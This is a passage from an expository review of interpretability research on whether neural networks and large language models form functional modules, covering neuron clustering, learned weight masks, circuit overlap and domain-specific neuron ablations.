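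Lange and colleagues applied this to 249 small perceptrons trained on MNIST with different amounts of dropout, L1 penalty or L2 penalty. Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster had become near-copies of one another. They say this has little to do with what people normally mean by a module, and suggest that it may also explain why dropout made weights easier to cluster in Filan and colleagues' earlier experiments.

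### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Whether two neurons count as similar depends on the measure. Lange and colleagues compared four measures, each with and without a correction for differences in scale. Two are "upstream" measures of what drives the neurons, namely how much their activations vary together across images and whether they are sensitive to the same changes in the pixels. The other two are "downstream" measures of what the neurons affect, namely whether they push the output scores in the same directions and how much one neuron's effect on the error depends on the other neuron.

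Even in simple cases, comparing neurons by what they respond to (upstream) and by what they affect (downstream) can give different results. Suppose two neurons both respond to a closed loop in a handwritten digit, but one raises the score for 8 while the other lowers the score for 1. They are alike only upstream. Two neurons that respond to loops in different places but both raise the score for 8 are alike downstream, though they may be quite different upstream.

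In the trained networks, measures from the same family usually produced similar clusters, but upstream and downstream clusters had little in common. Lange and colleagues found the same split in 500 untrained networks, so training did not cause it, and training narrowed it slightly. Much of the agreement between the downstream measures was also present before training, so it is not in itself a sign of learned organisation. Agreement between the upstream measures appeared only after training.

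Hod and colleagues' coherence test is an upstream measure and their importance test is a downstream one, so a network can easily pass one and fail the other, as the small CNNs did. Lange and colleagues caution that recognising digits may not have a meaningfully modular solution. If so, their networks had no real modules for either family of measures to find.

### Two modules with a controlled number of connections

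A task with obvious parts avoids that problem. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two modules and controlled the number of connections between them. Each module was a small recurrent network, whose neurons also feed back into one another over several time steps. In the main experiment, each module had 25 neurons and saw its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each module could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, odd or even.

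If a fraction *p* of the possible connections between the modules is present in each direction, and each module is fully connected inside, the structural modularity is

Q = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*).

It runs from 0, when everything is connected, to a maximum of ½, when the modules are separate. The formula gives these values for modules of 25 neurons:

| Share of connections present (*p*) | Connections in each direction | Q |
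|---|---|---|
| 100% | 625 | 0 |
| 17.6% | 110 | 0.35 |
| 11.1% | 69 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.16% | 1 | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a new classifier to recognise each digit from one module's activity. They trained another on both modules together and recorded how much worse it did at each digit when they silenced one module. They also checked whether a module's activity stayed similar when they held one digit fixed and changed the other. Each method scores how strongly a module is linked to a digit, from 0 to 1. The module's preference is the difference between its scores for the two digits, and the network's specialisation is half the difference between the two modules' preferences. If each module perfectly encodes its own digit and scores 0.5 on the other, the preferences are +0.5 and −0.5 and the specialisation is 0.5. The specialisation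 is 0 if both modules encode both digits perfectly.

Specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, a level network scientists would consider very modular. All three measures rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Béna and Goodman had concluded in a 2023 draft of the study that structural modularity does not generally guarantee specialisation except at extreme levels.

The number of connections between the modules makes the weak specialisation less surprising. At a Q of 0.4, two modules of 25 neurons still have 69 connections in each direction, far more than they need to exchange one bit. As Q rises from 0.4 to 0.49, the number of connections between the modules falls by a factor of eleven. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity, but it is widely used on maps of brain wiring. Their result is a reason not to infer separate functions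 from a high Q there either.

A network could also score low on these measures of specialisation when its modules do mostly separate work. A new classifier can find information about the other digit in a module even if the original network never uses that information there. The silencing test has a similar limitation because it measures the effect on a newly trained readout instead of on the original task.

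### Scarce resources and changes over time

Specialisation became stronger when resources were scarce, but which resource mattered most depended on the architecture. When each module received only its own digit, it was the number of connections between modules, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. The number of neurons in each module mattered most when both modules received both digits. Béna and Goodman found that these modules specialised, though less strongly, once they were too small for either to recognise both digits alone. Forcing the output through a bottleneck of five neurons also increased specialisation.

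Specialisation also depended on the task. It fell when the two digits matched more often than they would by chance, because recognising one digit gave information about the other. It was stronger when the modules had to read letters from two separate sets. When each module had its own output and the more confident output was used as the answer, one module often determined the answer while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a division of labour, although their measures count it as a lack of specialisation.

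Specialisation also changed while a network was running. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. In another experiment the digits appeared at random times, and a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise on the other module's digit. The weights are the same at every time step, so a score computed from them alone cannot capture these changes.

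### What missing connections show

Completely separating parts of a layer can have a much clearer effect. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers whose designers had split some layers into branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. The first layer of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, has two branches. One learned mostly black-and-white edge detectors and the other mostly colour detectors, and the same division appeared when researchers retrained the network or used different photographs. In one layer of another classifier, InceptionV1, all 30 neurons that detect curves and related shapes were in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The probability of this by chance is below 1 in 10²⁰, but the branch also uses larger filters than its neighbours, which may have contributed to the grouping.

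The branches may partly reflect an organisation that would exist without them. In versions of InceptionV1 whose first two layers have no branches, Voss and colleagues found that the largest source of variation in the weights between those layers separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones. Here wiring does reflect function, at least in terms of what neurons detect. Voss and colleagues did not disable the branches to see which abilities each one supports.

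Missing connections therefore support firmer conclusions than strong ones. A group of neurons cannot respond to an input that has no path to it, but an input that does have a path may still not affect the group. Béna and Goodman's experiments also show that even sparse connections can be enough to mix two functions. In a transformer, the residual stream provides paths nearly everywhere.

The three main sets of experiments here all used image-processing networks. Wang's ablation of 30 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model, closely resembles their importance test. The effect was far larger than in the image classifiers, but the ablation covered a single group that Wang chose for its known function.

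## Finding subnetworks with learned masks

Researchers can start from a function and look for the weights that carry it out, instead of clustering a network by its structure and then looking for what each group does. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this by learning a mask, a list of zeros and ones that keeps some of a trained network's weights and deletes the rest. They masked weights rather than neurons because two functions can share a neuron but use different connections into and out of it.

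### Learning a mask

The experimenter trains a network on a full task, freezes its weights, and chooses a subtask, such as the addition problems in a mixture of addition and multiplication. Each weight *w*ᵢ then gets an adjustable number *l*ᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

σ(*l*ᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*ᵢ)).

This probability starts at 0.9. At every training step, a random draw gives each weight a value *b*ᵢ of 0 or 1, and the network runs on examples of the subtask with the weights *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. Training adjusts only the *l*ᵢ, so as to minimise

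(error on the subtask) + α Σ *l*ᵢ.

Because of the second term, a weight survives only if deleting it would raise the error enough. A jump from 0 to 1 has no usable slope, so the method computes gradients as if the choice were smooth. At the end, it keeps the weights with a keep probability above ½ and removes the rest. The mask has to be binary because fractional values could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

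If the penalty α is too small, the mask keeps weights that the subtask doesn't need, which exaggerates sharing. If α is too large, the mask deletes weights that the subtask needs. Csordás and colleagues chose α by training a mask on the full task, raising α until accuracy began to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

A mask for subtask A should leave the network able to do A but not B. That result shows only that the kept weights are sufficient for A, so the experimenter also inverts the mask, deleting the weights it had kept and restoring the others. If A now fails and B still works, B did not need the deleted weights. If inverting B's mask makes B fail while A still works, the two results together form a double dissociation.

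### Specialisation and reuse

Csordás and colleagues looked for two properties that a network made of reusable parts should have. The first, specialisation, means that different functions use different weights. The second, reuse, means that the same function uses the same weights wherever the network performs it.

To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that specified the operation. The operations shared all other inputs and the outputs, which favoured shared weights. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair, so that a network could avoid learning addition twice by sending both pairs through one adder. They used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and a feedforward network with wide hidden layers.

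In both experiments, every mask preserved its own function perfectly and cut accuracy on the other function to 3% or less (chance is about 1%). The inverted masks gave more varied results.

| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on the first function | Accuracy on the second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, add or multiply | those kept for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward, add or multiply | those kept for multiplication | 20% | 17% |
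| LSTM, add or multiply | those kept for addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM, add or multiply | those kept for multiplication | 1% | 2% |
| Feedforward, two additions | those kept for pair 1 | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward, two additions | those kept for pair 2 | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, two additions | those kept for pair 1 | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, two additions | those kept for pair 2 | 99% | 2% |

Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks tend to specialise but not to reuse parts. Their evidence against reuse is stronger than their evidence for specialisation. The only double dissociations in the table are between two copies of addition, where a network with reusable parts should show none. Addition and multiplication do not dissociate cleanly in either network, and Csordás and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the separation is limited. The two masks shared fewer weights in the hidden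 layers than near the inputs and outputs, but low overlap was partly inevitable because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which limits the overlap to about 0.26.

The separate inputs and outputs could explain the result for the two additions, since deleting a pair's input connections is enough to stop the network from adding that pair. Csordás and colleagues therefore inverted the masks only in the hidden layers and used the full-task mask for the input and output layers. The dissociation weakened but remained. In the feedforward network, deleting pair 1's hidden weights left accuracy at 7% on pair 1 and 62% on pair 2.

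When they kept the input and output layers complete, however, the same deletions left accuracy at about 90% on both pairs. The hidden layers evidently contained spare routes for each addition, which worked as long as they were still connected to the inputs and outputs. A mask can therefore pick out weights that are enough for a function but not necessary for it.

Reuse was also rare when the network learned several tasks in turn. Csordás and colleagues trained one network on 11 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels in a different scrambled order, and froze the weights that each version used. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each scrambling and reused the later layers. But it shared less than 20% of the weights until it ran out of free ones. They propose that it is hard to learn to send data from different sources to one module because the weights that route information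 in an ordinary network also transform it.

### Commands and photographs

The SCAN dataset tests whether networks can recombine what they have learned. The network must translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". Networks trained on some combinations usually fail on others, perhaps only because nothing in their training showed that a new word behaves like the familiar ones. To rule out this explanation, Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on all types of command, then trained masks on restricted sets, including one in which "jump" appeared only on its own.

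With only the weights kept for the restricted set, accuracy fell sharply on the missing combinations, such as "jump twice". If the network applied one rule for "twice" to every verb, those weights should have handled them too. In the LSTM, the mask had deleted almost half of the output-layer weights for "JUMP". Transformers trained on school mathematics also lost accuracy on hard problems when masks trained on easy problems were applied, although both sets follow the same rules. Csordás and colleagues infer that the networks had learned patterns specific to particular combinations.

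The penalty on kept weights weakens this inference. When "jump" only ever occurs alone, a short path from the word to the output is enough, and the penalty favours deleting everything else, including weights that belong to a general rule. The masked networks also did much better on the missing combinations than networks trained on the restricted set from the start, so the kept weights still generalised to some extent.

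Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10 and tested them on all ten. They left the output layer's mask unchanged, so the tenth class kept its connections there. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a small CNN, and by almost 100% for some classes in ResNet-110, a much deeper CNN. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. When the missing class was "airplane", the network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

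These class-specific effects are far larger than those Hod and colleagues found when they removed clusters, but the way the masks are trained encourages them. With no aeroplanes in the data, the network is wrong whenever it answers "airplane", so training favours masks that suppress that answer. Some of the drop in aeroplane accuracy may come from this suppression rather than from removing weights used only to recognise aeroplanes.

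### Subnetworks in untrained networks

A more general objection is that a mask may construct a solution instead of revealing one. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze networks at their random starting weights and trained only masks. These "supermasks" reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST, where an untrained network scores about 10%. Replacing each weight with a constant of the same sign and rescaling the remaining weights raised accuracy to 98.0%, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the best masks reached 76.5% and ordinary training 78.3%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that masking is a form of training.

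Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the result to ImageNet. Inside a random Wide ResNet-50 they found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34, a smaller standard classifier. Their explanation is a counting argument. Suppose that a given subnetwork has a tiny probability *q* of being good enough, and that there are *S* subnetworks. The probability that none is good enough is then roughly

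(1 − *q*)^*S*.

A network with N weights has 2^N subnetworks, so *S* grows fast enough to make this probability negligible in a wide enough network. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) extends the idea with a method that learns thousands of tasks using one fixed random network and a separate mask for each task.

A mask can produce a subnetwork that performs a task the full network does not, even when the network has only four connections. Suppose an output neuron has two connections from input *a*, with weights +1 and −1, and two from input *b* with the same weights, where *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1. The weights cancel, so the full network always outputs 0. A mask that keeps only the +1 connection from *a* makes the network output *a*, and one that keeps only the +1 connection from *b* makes it output *b*. Each masked network performs its own task perfectly and is at chance on the other.

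Csordás and colleagues reply that their networks are already trained and each subtask comes from the original training data, so the easiest way to do well is to select the computation that already does the subtask. They also tested this by masking only the earlier or only the later half of a network's layers. A new computation should not fit the unmasked half, which still works as before. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was the large feedforward network for two additions when they masked the early layers, but a smaller version of that network did not have this problem.

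Csordás and colleagues also tested whether masks find separate subnetworks even when two functions share weights. They edited a network trained on two additions so that both had identical input and output weights, which made the additions indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The two masks then coincided almost perfectly in those layers, so the low sharing in unedited networks is not simply a product of the method.

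### Tasks made of two rules

The most direct control is to run the whole analysis on untrained networks, as Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did in *Break It Down*. They tested whether a network that learns a rule made of two simpler rules, which they call subroutines, computes the two in separate subnetworks.

The networks had to pick the odd one out of four images. In one task, the three ordinary images each showed two shapes, one inside the other and touching it, and the odd image broke one or both conditions. Two other tasks each combined one of these conditions with the number of shapes. For language, the networks compared four sentences. The two subroutines identified whether a subject and its verb, or a noun and its pronoun, were singular or plural. The networks were ResNet50, a wider version of it, and BERT-Small, a transformer with four layers.

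Lepori and colleagues trained a mask for each subroutine. They tested each subnetwork on examples in which only its own subroutine identified the odd one out, and on examples in which only the other did. Then they deleted the subnetwork from the full network and repeated both tests. They counted any accuracy below the chance level of 25% as 25%, because a damaged network that is systematically wrong on one test could otherwise appear to show a dissociation. In the four-connection example, deleting the connection that carries *a* produces this pattern, because the output becomes −*a*, which is always wrong about *a* and right about *b* half the time.

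In all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, the subnetworks did significantly better on their own subroutine. After deletion, the gap between the two tests differed significantly from zero in only eight. ResNet50 showed a clear separation for both subroutines of the inside-and-number task. For the number-and-contact task, deleting the contact subnetwork had a selective effect, but deleting the number subnetwork did not. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this network handles contact in a small module and number more diffusely. The mask sizes do not fit this description well, because in two of the three ResNet50 models the contact masks kept 31% to 42% of the weights they could have deleted, while the number masks kept less than 3%.

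In untrained networks, masks also produced subnetworks that computed one subroutine and not the other, so passing that test is weak evidence about what training has built. Deletion gave different results. In an untrained ResNet50, it reduced accuracy to chance on everything. In BERT-Small, it often left the network good at the subroutine whose subnetwork had been deleted and bad at the other, the opposite of what a modular network should do. Three of ResNet50's six results did not differ significantly from the untrained control: both subroutines of the inside-and-contact task and the number subroutine of the number-and-contact task. All of BERT-Small's results differed significantly.

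The search for settings also favoured modularity. For each trained model and subroutine, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings. From those that produced masks with at least 90% accuracy, they chose the one with the largest selective effect after deletion on separate validation data. They reused these settings for the untrained networks rather than searching again, so the control does not show how large an effect such a search could produce alone.

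Pretraining BERT-Small on language made the separation more consistent, but pretraining had no clear benefit for images. The model could solve the language tasks without using grammar, since the subject is always the second word of the sentence, so these results are evidence only about whether the computations are separate.

### Circuits for editing strings

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) compared functions that are much more alike. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols. These included copy, repeat (write the string twice), echo (write the last symbol again at the end), reverse, swap (exchange the first and last symbols) and shift (move the first symbol to the end).

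Mondorf and colleagues used masks that selected activations instead of weights. Each mask left some outputs of the attention and MLP layers unchanged and fixed the rest at their averages over examples of the same operation. The unchanged outputs form the operation's circuit. The model has about 15,000 such outputs, whereas a mask over ResNet50 chooses among 28 million weights, so masking activations gives much less freedom to construct something new. They also trained each mask to reproduce the full model's output probabilities, including its mistakes, rather than the correct answers.

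As a further check, they wrote programs for four of the operations and compiled them into small transformers, so they knew in advance which neurons each program used. The masks recovered all of these neurons for copy, reverse and swap. The compiled echo model was right only 42% of the time, and its masked version reproduced that behaviour too. But these models are tiny and have none of the redundancy that complicated the double-addition experiment.

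In the trained model, most pairs of circuits had an overlap (IoU) between 0.20 and 0.30. Reverse, swap and shift overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42, and about 60% of the smaller circuit in each of these pairs lay inside the larger. The chance level for two sets of different sizes, holding fractions *p* and *q* of the components, is about

*pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*).

The copy circuit held about 13% of the activations and the repeat circuit about 20%, and random sets of those sizes would overlap by 0.09. Two random sets as large as the prepend circuit, the biggest at 39%, would overlap by 0.24. So an overlap of 0.25 is well above chance for small circuits but not for the largest ones. Part of the excess may only reflect the circuits relying on the same kind of layer, because circuits for single-string operations keep few of the decoder's activations outside the attention layers that read the input string.

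The circuit sizes depend on the penalty, and the repeat circuit has no sharp boundary. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, it grew from 20% of the activations to 65%, while its faithfulness rose only from 0.95 to 0.99, where 1 means that its output probabilities match the full model's exactly.

Running each circuit on the other operations showed more clearly what the circuits do. The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not repeat them. On swap examples, the copy circuit's faithfulness was 0.64 over the whole output but 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols, so it was mostly still copying. High overlap did not mean that circuits were interchangeable. The reverse circuit was right on 1% of swap examples and no shift examples, and the swap circuit was right on 27% of reverse examples.

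Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by leaving intact every activation that belonged to either one. The union of the repeat and reverse circuits performed echo with 78% accuracy, although neither circuit could do so alone. The union of swap and repeat reached 56% accuracy on reverse, compared with 27% for the better of the two circuits. They take this as a sign of some modularity. However, the full model performs echo almost perfectly, and the first union may have happened to include enough of the components it uses for that task.

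Combining circuits also destroyed abilities. When Mondorf and colleagues added the echo circuit to the reverse circuit, accuracy on echo was 6%, compared with 93% for the echo circuit alone. Adding the repeat circuit to the swap circuit reduced accuracy on repeat from 86% to zero. They kept activations outside the combined circuit at their averages for reverse in the first case and for swap in the second. Accuracy on those two operations fell much less, from 96% to 80% on reverse and from 94% to 84% on swap. The averages probably help determine which operation the network performs. If so, a circuit's behaviour depends partly on the values that replace the activations outside it.

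## Disabling neurons in large language models

Researchers who study large language models often score every neuron for its connection to a task, rather than learning a mask. They then disable the highest-scoring neurons and check which abilities get worse. Whether the neurons look specialised depends heavily on the scoring method.

### Units selected for language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, took their method for scoring units from brain imaging. Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find the most language-selective 1% of units in language models, then disabled them. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but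 with these units disabled it repeated the word "fool". Disabling the same number of random units did not change its continuation.

The selected units clearly matter for language, but this is at most half of a double dissociation. A model that can't form sentences also fails any other task it has to answer in words. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method gave mixed results for reasoning, and sets out to test both language and reasoning with a different method.

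### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues chose four domains that neuroscientists associate with separate networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people. They assembled 46 tasks, each made of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. For example, "86 + 15 =" might be paired with "86 + 16 =", and "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?" with the same question after a loss. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and analyzed only pairs for which a model got both answers right.

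To score the MLP neurons, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other:

score = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂m/∂z.

Here z is the neuron's activation, and m is the model's preference for the original prompt's answer over the alternative's. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after "The keys on the table" and 1 after "The key on the table", and raising it by 1 would raise the preference for "are" over "is" by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that detects the plural without influencing the verb scores 0. So does a neuron that is equally active after both prompts, even if the model needs it to produce any verb.

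The method assumes that effects grow linearly, so Han and colleagues checked it with real interventions. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for a source task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, and ran the model on a different target task. While the model processed one prompt of a pair, they replaced these neurons' activations with those from the other prompt. The table gives the results by domain, averaged over the models.

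| Domain (number of tasks) | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on own domain's tasks | Accuracy lost on other domains' tasks | Accuracy lost when other domains' neurons are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (8) | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Formal reasoning (20) | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 4.2 points |
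| Social reasoning (9) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |

Over all pairs of tasks, overlap averaged 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. Replacing a task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Both gaps appeared in all six models.

The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs of source and target. Many formal reasoning tasks are also variants of one another, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words. If each domain counts equally, the average same-domain accuracy loss is 19.1 points. Language is the most clearly separate domain. For social reasoning, the differences in accuracy loss are not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15).

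### Overlap compared with chance

The overlaps are raw IoU values, so the chance level for comparison is the 0.05% calculated earlier for random sets of 0.1% of neurons. Tasks from different domains therefore overlap about 60 times as much as expected by chance, and tasks from the same domain about 260 times as much. If two sets of equal size have an overlap of J, they share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their members. Two tasks from the same domain thus share about 23% of their top neurons, and even two from different domains share about 6%, compared with 0.1% for random sets.

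Some of the overlap beyond chance may arise because the top neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, which narrows the pool they come from. But even if every top neuron came from the same tenth of the network, random sets would overlap by only 0.5%.

Han and colleagues also varied the number of neurons per task. The next table shows overlaps averaged over the six models, and accuracy losses for one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, averaged equally over the four domains.

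| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap expected by chance | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

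When the top 5% of neurons are selected for each task, the sets for tasks from the same domain overlap only 1.4 times as much as those for tasks from different domains. Chance would account for only a quarter of the 10.2% overlap across domains. So a task's most important neurons are fairly specific to its domain, but the many neurons ranked below them are shared much more widely.

### What the replaced neurons still do

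The choice of replacement value matters here as it did in the four-neuron networks. Both versions of an addition problem have the same grammar, so swapping in a grammar neuron's activation from the other version barely changes its value. The swap therefore hardly tests whether arithmetic depends on that neuron. But for a neuron that handles the task being tested, the swap can disrupt the answer more than removing the neuron would, because the new value is evidence for the wrong answer.

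Setting the neurons to their average or to zero avoids both problems, but it can give them values they rarely take. Han and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-32B. Each table cell shows the percentage points of accuracy lost on the neurons' own domain, then on the other domains.

| Neurons replaced | Swapped between prompts | Set to average | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
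| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The separation remains, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the swap. But the losses are much smaller, under four points for physical and social reasoning. The model evidently keeps most of its ability in a domain without these neurons, either because 0.1% is only a small part of what it uses or because other components compensate.

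### Controls for the wording of the tasks

Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, so their neurons might overlap only because their prompts are alike. Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap alone and compared the groups with the four domains, using an index that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. The groups based on neuron overlap scored 0.78, while those based on the best measure of prompt similarity, from a model trained to compare the meanings of sentences, scored 0.39. These controls don't account for similarity between answers. Most arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, and the neurons were scored at the last token before the answer, so some of the overlap may come from neurons that help produce a certain type of answer.

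As another control, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the others. Overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but most of this came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6, which was barely significant. Han and colleagues conclude that the finer divisions appear only in models that can solve the tasks.

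GPT-2 is a weaker control than it looks. It usually preferred the same answer for both prompts of a reasoning pair, which left few changes in the answer whose causes could be traced. GPT-2 is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models, so an untrained or half-trained copy of one of them would be a closer comparison.

### Languages and academic subjects

Another study found little specialisation for different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, examined 939,008 MLP neurons in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They scored neurons by activity. A neuron's share for domain *d* is

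M_d / Σ M,

where M_d is its average absolute activation on texts from that domain and the sum runs over four domains. A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each domain, and one that is active in only one domain has a share of 1 for it.

When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons had a share above 0.60. When the domains were academic subjects (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), no neuron in any model had a share above 0.60, and 99% of the neurons in each model had a highest share of 0.388 or less.

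Armstrong and colleagues then set the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each domain to zero, and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons. For languages and code, they measured damage as the rise in the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. A rise of 1 means the model typically gives that token about 2.7 times less probability. Disabling a domain's own neurons caused average rises of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 in that domain in the three models, and the average effect on the other domains was close to zero. In Mistral-7B, disabling the Chinese neurons caused a rise of 0.013 for English and 8.58 for Chinese, which makes the correct Chinese token typically more than 5,000 times less probable.

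The paper also cites the small overlap between these sets, at most 0.003, as a sign of separation, but this adds little evidence because the scoring method itself keeps the sets apart. A neuron's shares add up to 1, so a high share for one domain leaves little for the others. Most pairs of subject sets overlap by 0.0015 or less, whereas random sets of 2% would overlap by about 0.010.

Disabling the neurons for an academic subject lowered accuracy (where 1 is perfect) by an average of 0.12 to 0.18 on that subject and 0.03 to 0.08 on the others. Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage as "flat", although it was up to 2.4 times larger on the neurons' own subject. Some of the damage was general, since disabling the neurons for elementary science harmed every subject. A simple classifier could still identify a question's subject from the model's activations with more than 85% accuracy. The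 models therefore represent the subject, but do not depend on a separate group of highly active neurons to answer questions about it.

The neurons for computer code also mattered for mathematics. On word problems written in English, disabling them lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than disabling random neurons did. Disabling the Spanish neurons lowered it by at most four points, and disabling the Chinese neurons lowered it by ten in Llama-3.2-3B and hardly at all in the other two models. Each result rests on only 150 problems, so small differences are unreliable, and disabling random neurons raised one model's score by five points. But the effect of the code neurons is large in all three models, and it agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that mathematics and code share neurons.

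Armstrong and colleagues propose that separate neurons develop for different kinds of text when those texts use different tokens. Chinese and English texts have few tokens in common, so training on one rarely disturbs the weights that serve the other. Questions about biology and physics, however, use mostly the same words. The idea is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by varying the training data. They also measured damage to languages by how well the model predicted running text, but damage to subjects by how well it answered multiple-choice questions.

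### Why the two studies seem to disagree

It is surprising that physical and social reasoning acquire their own neurons if subjects discussed in the same language don't. The scoring methods explain part of the difference. A neuron can be active during both biology and history questions but affect only the biology answers. Scoring by activity would then show no preference, while scoring by attribution would link the neuron to biology. A neuron can also be active without being needed. Armstrong and colleagues cite work by Le and Li in which disabling neurons selected by how often they fired for a language had almost no language-specific effect.

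Han and colleagues grouped tasks by the type of reasoning they require, whereas academic subjects group questions by topic. Questions on quite different topics may require the same skills, such as recalling a fact or ruling out a wrong option.

The number of disabled neurons also matters. Armstrong and colleagues disabled 2% of neurons at a time, 20 times the share in Han and colleagues' main experiment. When Han and colleagues replaced 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, same-domain damage was nine times as large as damage to other domains. When they replaced 5%, it was only 2.6 times as large, which is close to the ratio of 2.4 for academic subjects.

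Model size may also contribute, since Han and colleagues' smallest model is more than three times as large as Armstrong and colleagues' largest. But specialisation did not rise steadily with size across Han and colleagues' models, which range from 24 to 123 billion parameters. Neither team applied the other's scoring method to its own models, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

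### Neurons that every task needs

Both methods also leave out neurons that all tasks rely on. Attribution misses those that are equally active on both prompts of a pair, and Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for such neurons. They gave models four prompts that called for different abilities and kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four. They also counted channels in the attention layers as neurons.

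In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this procedure selected 90 neurons, or 0.007% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy to 0 on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problem-solving, while disabling 90 random neurons barely changed it. Setting the 90 selected neurons to their average activation lowered accuracy just as much. Guessing would score about 25% on the multiple-choice general knowledge test, so a score of 0 suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers.

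The specialised neurons therefore work alongside a small core that every ability depends on. If a model can still do arithmetic after its language neurons are disabled, then arithmetic does not need those neurons, but the result does not show that arithmetic could run on its own.

### Grouping neurons without labels

The experiments so far began with categories that people chose. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let an algorithm choose them for three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It sorts neurons and texts into *K* groups at once, so that each group of neurons is especially active on its own group of texts. The algorithm maximises

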